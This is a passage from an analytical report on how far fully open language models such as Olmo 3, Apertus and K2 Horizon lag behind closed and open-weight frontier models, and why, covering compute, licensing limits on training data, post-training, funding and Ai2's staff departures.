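A rough estimate is still possible by using an open-weight model as a stand-in. Olmo 3 Think scored slightly below Qwen 3 32B in Ai2's tests. Qwen 3 32B has no ECI, but its larger sibling, Qwen 3 235B, does. K2 Think V2 can be compared with the July 2025 version of Qwen 3 235B, which it roughly matched in mathematics and trailed in science. The ECI scores in this table are from the May 2026 data:

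| Fully open model | Stand-in | ECI of stand-in | First closed model to reach it | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, November 2025 | Qwen 3 235B, April 2025 | 139.7 | o1 (142.8), December 2024 | At least 11 months |
| K2 Think V2, January 2026 | Qwen 3 235B, July 2025 | 145.8 | o3 (147.3), April 2025 | At least 9 months |

These lags are minimums if the stand-ins are at least as capable as the fully open models. This assumption is fairly safe for Olmo, because its stand-in is about seven times as large as the Qwen model that Olmo nearly matched. It is less safe for K2 Think V2, because the comparison covers only two mathematics competitions and one science test.

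Olmo's eleven-month lag may be largely due to its small size. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the closed frontier within a year. A compressed 32-billion-parameter model fits on such a card.

### A worked example: Nemotron 3 Ultra

Nemotron 3 Ultra is nearly fully open, as Nvidia released much of its training data but not all. In June 2026 it scored 47.7 on version 4 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Kimi K2.6 scored 53.9 on the same version, and the best closed models scored about 60.

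Nemotron was therefore about 12 points behind the best closed models, with Kimi roughly halfway between them.

Gemini 3 Pro had scored 48 in November 2025, which puts Nemotron between six and seven months behind closed models. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, had passed Nemotron's score by 20 April, so Nemotron was at least six weeks behind open-weight models, and more if another one did so earlier.

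These figures suggest what a developer with Nvidia's resources can achieve while sharing most of its data. They don't measure the lag for fully open models in June, which was probably longer.

### K2 Horizon

On 3 September 2026, MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models released K2 Horizon, a family of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 23 billion parameters for each token. Its total parameter count is more than five times that of K2-V2 or the larger Apertus model.

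The institute's own statements conflict on whether K2 Horizon was fully open at launch. In MBZUAI's announcement, Hector Liu, director of the institute's Silicon Valley laboratory, said every model came with its weights, code and training data. A Reuters story in the Express Tribune, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), repeated the claim in its headline. But the download page for the largest model, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, offered only the final weights, with the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints promised for later. The day after the launch, Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *K2 Horizon* that the training data was still missing. One model was also unfinished, since MBZUAI-IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* describes a checkpoint from the first stage of the final training, with the finished version still to come.

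By November the institute was describing a complete release. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) lists the pretraining data, training logs, code and checkpoints from every stage as available. Four of the six models were pretrained on the same 22 trillion tokens of text. The institute also released the software pipelines that built its data and generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text.

On this account, K2 Horizon went from open-weight to fully open between early September and 16 November. Its status is still uncertain because a fully open release needs both pretraining and post-training data, and the paper's abstract names the pretraining data but not the post-training data. An item-by-item check like the one the European Open Source AI Index made for Olmo 3.1 would show whether the release is fully open.

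If K2 Horizon qualifies, it is probably the most capable fully open model so far. Its largest version scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). That is 30 points more than its predecessor, so the predecessor scored about 17. If the predecessor was K2 Think V2 or K2-V2, its strength in competition mathematics didn't carry over to the index's broader mix of tests, and the nine-month minimum for K2 Think V2 is probably far too low.

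Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared, and it isn't clear that K2 Horizon's September score of 47 comes from version 4, so it may not be comparable with Nemotron's 47.7. If the score is from version 4, K2 Horizon was about nine and a half months behind Gemini 3 Pro when its weights came out, and at least four and a half months behind Kimi K2.6. If it is from a newer and harder version, a 47 indicates a stronger model and the lag is shorter.

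The lag also depends on which release date is used. Someone who needs the training data couldn't count on having it until November. Measured from 16 November, the lag behind Gemini 3 Pro would be twelve months under the version 4 assumption.

The institute's own comparisons are more favourable. *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8* calls the model competitive with closed frontier models and says it matches or beats open-weight mixture-of-experts models up to 2.6 times its size on tests of using tools, working in a command line and completing long tasks. That upper limit is about 975 billion parameters, roughly the size of Kimi K2, so the claim doesn't cover Kimi K3, which is almost three times that size. Xing is more cautious about the family as a whole, writing that the models lead or compete with strong open models of their own size on agentic and coding benchmarks.

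## Why do fully open models lag?

Developers of fully open models train with less computing power and smaller budgets than the leading companies, and they exclude some kinds of text from training. The difference in computing power is the easiest of these to measure, and it probably explains much of the gap between Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 models of the same size. It explains less of the gap at the frontier, partly because the fully open Apertus 70B used about as much computing power as Kimi K2.5, but its base model scored far lower than Olmo 3's.

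### Computing power

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that the hardware carries out. Walsh and colleagues use a standard approximation of six operations per parameter for every training token. Ai2 pretrained Olmo 3 32B on about 5.9 trillion tokens, so

6 × 32 billion × 5.9 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

For mixture-of-experts models, only the active parameters count. The first three rows below use this formula, and the others are estimates by Epoch AI, which labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

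| Model | Kind | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Olmo 3 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Fully open | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1 | – |
| Apertus 70B | Fully open | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 | – |
| Qwen 3 32B | Open-weight | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 6 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open-weight | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 4 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 5 | 148.2 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 58 | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 440 | 147.4 |

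Qwen 3 32B offers the clearest comparison with Olmo 3 32B, because it is the same size but was trained on about six times as many tokens. Ettinger and colleagues report that training Olmo 3 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 processors, including about nine days of post-training. Training on six times as many tokens would have taken the same processors more than nine months before post-training could start. That is longer than the seven months by which Olmo 3 Think trailed Qwen 3.

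Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the whole run at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per processor-hour. Training on six times the tokens would have cost about $14 million, which is more but not impossible. Nobody has trained that model, so we can only guess how much of the gap it would have closed. Each additional trillion tokens usually helps less than the one before.

There is also some evidence that Ai2 uses its computing power well. Walsh and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against pretraining compute and found OLMo 2 on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no model in the comparison scored higher with the same compute or less. Ai2 chose the benchmarks, but the result counts against the idea that publishing everything makes training inefficient.

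Apertus shows that compute alone doesn't determine how well a fully open model scores. Xu and colleagues say the original Apertus models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the 70-billion-parameter version used nearly six times the compute of Olmo 3 32B. Yet its base model averages 11 points lower on Ai2's tests. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Apertus, because its training covered more than 1,000 languages and the tests mostly cover English, mathematics and code. Both models are fully open, so openness can't explain the difference between them.

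Compute predicts rank even less well among the strongest models. If Epoch AI's speculative figure is right, Grok 4 used 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scores slightly lower. GPT-4, from March 2023, used five times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scores 20 points lower. Developers have since learned to get far more out of the same amount of compute, which benefits those who started late.

One of those improvements is the mixture-of-experts design, which neither Olmo 3 nor Apertus uses. Ai2 trained a small mixture-of-experts model in 2024, and in October 2026 it released Olmo-core 3, training software redesigned for large models of this kind. Fully open developers can adopt the design as freely as anyone else, but building the software takes time and engineers.

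The formula covers the final pretraining run but leaves out failed runs, small experiments and most of the compute used in post-training. The ratios in the table therefore don't reflect the advantage of a company that can afford a hundred trial runs before the final one.

### Text a developer can't publish

A developer that publishes its training data shows every copyright holder which works it used. Keeping the data private doesn't prevent lawsuits, as The New York Times' case against OpenAI and Microsoft shows, but it makes the evidence harder to get. A developer that keeps its data private can also pay for a publisher's archive or train on its own users' documents. A fully open developer usually can't, because permission to train on a text rarely includes permission to publish it.

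Some fully open developers restrict their training data further. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers to stay out, and many have used it to block AI companies since mid-2023. The *Apertus* team applied these requests retroactively, removing pages that crawlers had collected before the owners objected. The team chose to do this, and full openness doesn't require it. Apple, which doesn't release its training data, also honours robots.txt requests.

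Several of the people behind Apertus had already measured how excluding sites that block AI crawlers affects a model's performance. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the other on the same collection without any site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025. The filter removed 8% of the tokens. On ten tests of general knowledge and language, the model trained on filtered data averaged 42.8 and the other averaged 42.5.

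The filtered model leads only because it scored 5 points higher on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without that test, the unfiltered model leads by 0.3 points. Either way, the difference is too small to mean much. Removing another 1,158 news sites also had almost no effect, probably because other websites republish so much news.

Fan and colleagues did find that filtering hurt performance on medical questions. They took a filtered model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the blocked medical pages. Adding those pages raised its score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on another set of health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. The filtered models were also worse at handling facts from tables and at rejecting deliberately falsified claims.

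These models are small and barely beat random guessing on some tests. A larger model might make better use of the missing pages, but Fan and colleagues leave that question open. More websites may also have opted out since January 2025.

Using only openly licensed or public-domain text is a much stricter rule. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a collection of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, old books and open-source code. To test its quality, the team trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from different collections. Some of the results:

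| Training text | Licensing | ARC (school science) | MMLU (general knowledge) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | PIQA (physical common sense) | Average of 7 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile, filtered | Open | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 40.8 |
| Common Corpus | Open | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 37.6 |
| The Pile | Unrestricted | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 39.6 |
| FineWeb | Unrestricted | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 43.7 |

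Training on openly licensed text instead of FineWeb, a large collection of ordinary web pages, lowers scores by about 3 points. The two datasets give level results on science and general knowledge, and FineWeb's lead comes mostly from common-sense questions. People write about hobbies, sport and daily life on personal blogs, and few blogs carry an open licence.

The team then trained Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens. It averaged 54.7 on eleven tests, against 53.4 for the first LLaMA 7B, which was trained on the same number of tokens. That lead comes from two programming tests, and on the other nine Comma averaged 58.9, a point below LLaMA. Qwen 3 8B averaged 71.3 on all eleven, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

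The amount of openly licensed text is a bigger problem than its quality. After filtering, the Common Pile holds roughly 460 billion tokens of distinct text, about an eightieth of what Qwen 3 was trained on. To reach 1 trillion tokens, the team had to repeat many sources six times. For a 2-trillion-token version, it repeated some up to 16 times, and the average score rose by less than 3 points. A developer that used only openly licensed text would run out long before it matched Qwen 3's training.

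One way around the shortage is to add synthetic or instruction-like text. *MixtureVitae* (2025) reports that 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on a mostly permissively licensed mixture, rich in instructions and worked reasoning, came close to models trained on unrestricted web text. But *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) traces almost all of that result to two of its eleven tests, which reward familiarity with instruction-like material. On the other nine, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu scores 64 and the MixtureVitae model scores 59.

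So strict licensing seems to lower scores by 3 to 5 points at this small scale, while respecting opt-outs barely lowers them outside specialist fields. Only the second result applies directly to Apertus, and neither explains Olmo 3's lag, because Ai2 doesn't limit itself to openly licensed pages. But Ai2 can't use private and commercially licensed text. None of these experiments tests how much such text would add, since nobody without it can run the comparison.

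### Post-training

Much of the recent progress in reasoning has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. DeepSeek built both the May 2025 version of R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on its earlier V3 model. Epoch AI's compute estimates for the two differ by only 5%, yet V3.2 scores 4 ECI points higher. The error ranges overlap and DeepSeek also changed other things, but the improvement clearly didn't require a much bigger pretraining run.

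Fully open developers can do this too, at least for problems with checkable answers. They can release the problems, the checking programs and the training code. The training needn't be expensive. The extra reinforcement learning behind Olmo 3.1 Think used about 8% as much processor time as the whole original run, or roughly $226,000 at $2 an hour, and moved the model from just below Qwen 3 32B to just above it. Finding the right settings costs more. Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage of post-training several times because post-training has less theory to guide it than pretraining does.

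Agents are harder to develop openly because a model learning to use software or search the web needs environments to practise in, such as a code repository with tests or a working copy of a website. Large companies can build or buy these in bulk and keep them private. A fully open developer can't include the live web in a release, so Ai2 trained a 4-billion-parameter research agent entirely in simulated search environments and released the framework that generates them (*Introducing DR Tulu 2*, 1 December 2026). With this approach, agent training can be open, but one small agent is little evidence that simulations can replace everything the leading companies use.

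User feedback may be the hardest to replace. A popular chatbot gives its developer a constant supply of real requests and signs of which answers people liked. Ai2 and the Apertus team have far fewer users, and they couldn't publish private conversations without consent. Xu and colleagues instead collected answers from a pool of models, had a model judge them, and released the judged answers and the preference pairs built from them. Only companies with large user bases can tell how much better real feedback is, and they have little reason to publish the comparison.

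Distillation, training on another model's outputs, helps fully open models. Ai2 used Alibaba's QwQ-32B to generate some of Olmo 3's reasoning data, so it benefited somewhat from Alibaba's larger budget without paying for it. This may be one reason Olmo 3 lagged less after post-training than as a base model. Without open-weight models to distill from, the best fully open models would probably be further behind.

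Relying on distillation builds in some delay, because a developer can't train on a teacher model's outputs until the teacher exists. Developers of closed models generally forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, so open-weight models are safer teachers. Reinforcement learning can still make the student better than its teacher at particular skills. Distillation also limits how open the student's development can be. For example, Ai2 can publish every answer that QwQ-32B wrote, but not QwQ-32B's training data.

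### Money and people

In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded Ai2 its biggest known grant, $152 million over five years, to build open models for scientific research. That averages about $30 million a year, which could pay for a pretraining run as long as Qwen 3 32B's but must also cover hardware, staff and models for science. Ai2's rivals can afford many such runs.

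On 12 March 2026, GeekWire reported that Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving because he wanted to work at the frontier of large-scale AI. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and questioned whether trying to keep pace was the best use of donations. Later that month, GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi and three colleagues, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo.

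By May, at least ten people had gone from Ai2 to Microsoft, including Pete Walsh and Luca Soldaini, the first two names on the OLMo 2 report. GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* describes the group as including the core of the OLMo effort.

People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that money was part of the reason. Ai2's main backer, the Fund for Science and Technology, was replacing its annual funding with grants for specific proposals, and they expected it to favour applications of AI over new foundation models. The fund replied that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that it was still developing its own strategy. Hilf said that work on OLMo would continue and that all of Ai2's 2026 programmes were fully funded. In May, an Ai2 spokesperson described the departures as "a small number" and pointed to a new computing cluster paid for by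 the $152 million award.

Ai2 has kept pretraining models since then. It presented work on Olmo Hybrid at a conference in October, and on 30 November it began a week of releases that included Olmicro. But the largest Olmicro model took only about a thirteenth as much compute to train as Olmo 3 32B. The evidence so far fits both accounts, because Ai2 has continued pretraining but hasn't used these releases to try to catch up with frontier models.

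Ai2 had finished Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 months before the departures, so the departures can't explain the lags measured for those models. They could make the lag of Ai2's next model longer, because training a large model well depends on experience that no release fully captures, and Ai2 lost a lot of that experience within a few months.

### Does openness itself cost capability?

Universities and nonprofits publish their data so that others can study it, while companies that sell access to models have good reasons not to. Fully open models would therefore tend to come from poorer developers even if publishing everything had no effect on quality. Separating the effect of funding from the effect of openness requires rich developers that share their data, and there are two reasonable candidates.

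Nvidia is the richer developer, and its Nemotron 3 Ultra trailed the best open-weight models by at least six weeks. That may be a much shorter lag than any fully open model of Olmo's generation had. Nvidia has also released some of the best training text available. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* compared public collections by training 1.7-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens, and the models trained on Nvidia's Nemotron-CC-HQ had the highest average score. Evidently, a developer can share most of its data and still stay close to the leaders.

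But Nvidia doesn't share all of it. The part it withholds may be a small remainder that it has no right to publish, or it may be the part that matters most. Outsiders can't tell which, so Nvidia's success is good evidence that partial openness does a developer little harm, but weaker evidence about full openness.

MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models made its earlier K2 models fully open and promised the same for K2 Horizon, whose largest model scored far higher. The institute changed the size, architecture, data and post-training, so the improvement has no single cause, but a commitment to openness didn't prevent it. If the largest model was among the four trained on 22 trillion tokens, its pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Some of its remaining lag behind Moonshot's models could therefore also be due to compute.

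Openness might still hold developers back indirectly, because a developer that gives everything away has less to sell and so less to spend on the next model. Nvidia can accept this because open models help it sell chips, and the Abu Dhabi institute doesn't depend on selling access to its models. Ai2, however, has to persuade donors and grant-makers to fund it. Openness may therefore contribute to Ai2's small budget, so the two explanations are compatible.

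Openness also helps competitors. Alibaba can use anything Ai2 publishes, including its cleaned data and failed experiments, while Ai2 gets only weights and a technical report from Alibaba. This makes it harder for a fully open model to stay ahead for long, though it doesn't make Olmo itself any worse.

A direct test would be to train the same large model twice, once on all the developer's data and once on only the data it can publish. Nvidia is well placed to do this because it already decides which of its data to release and which to keep.
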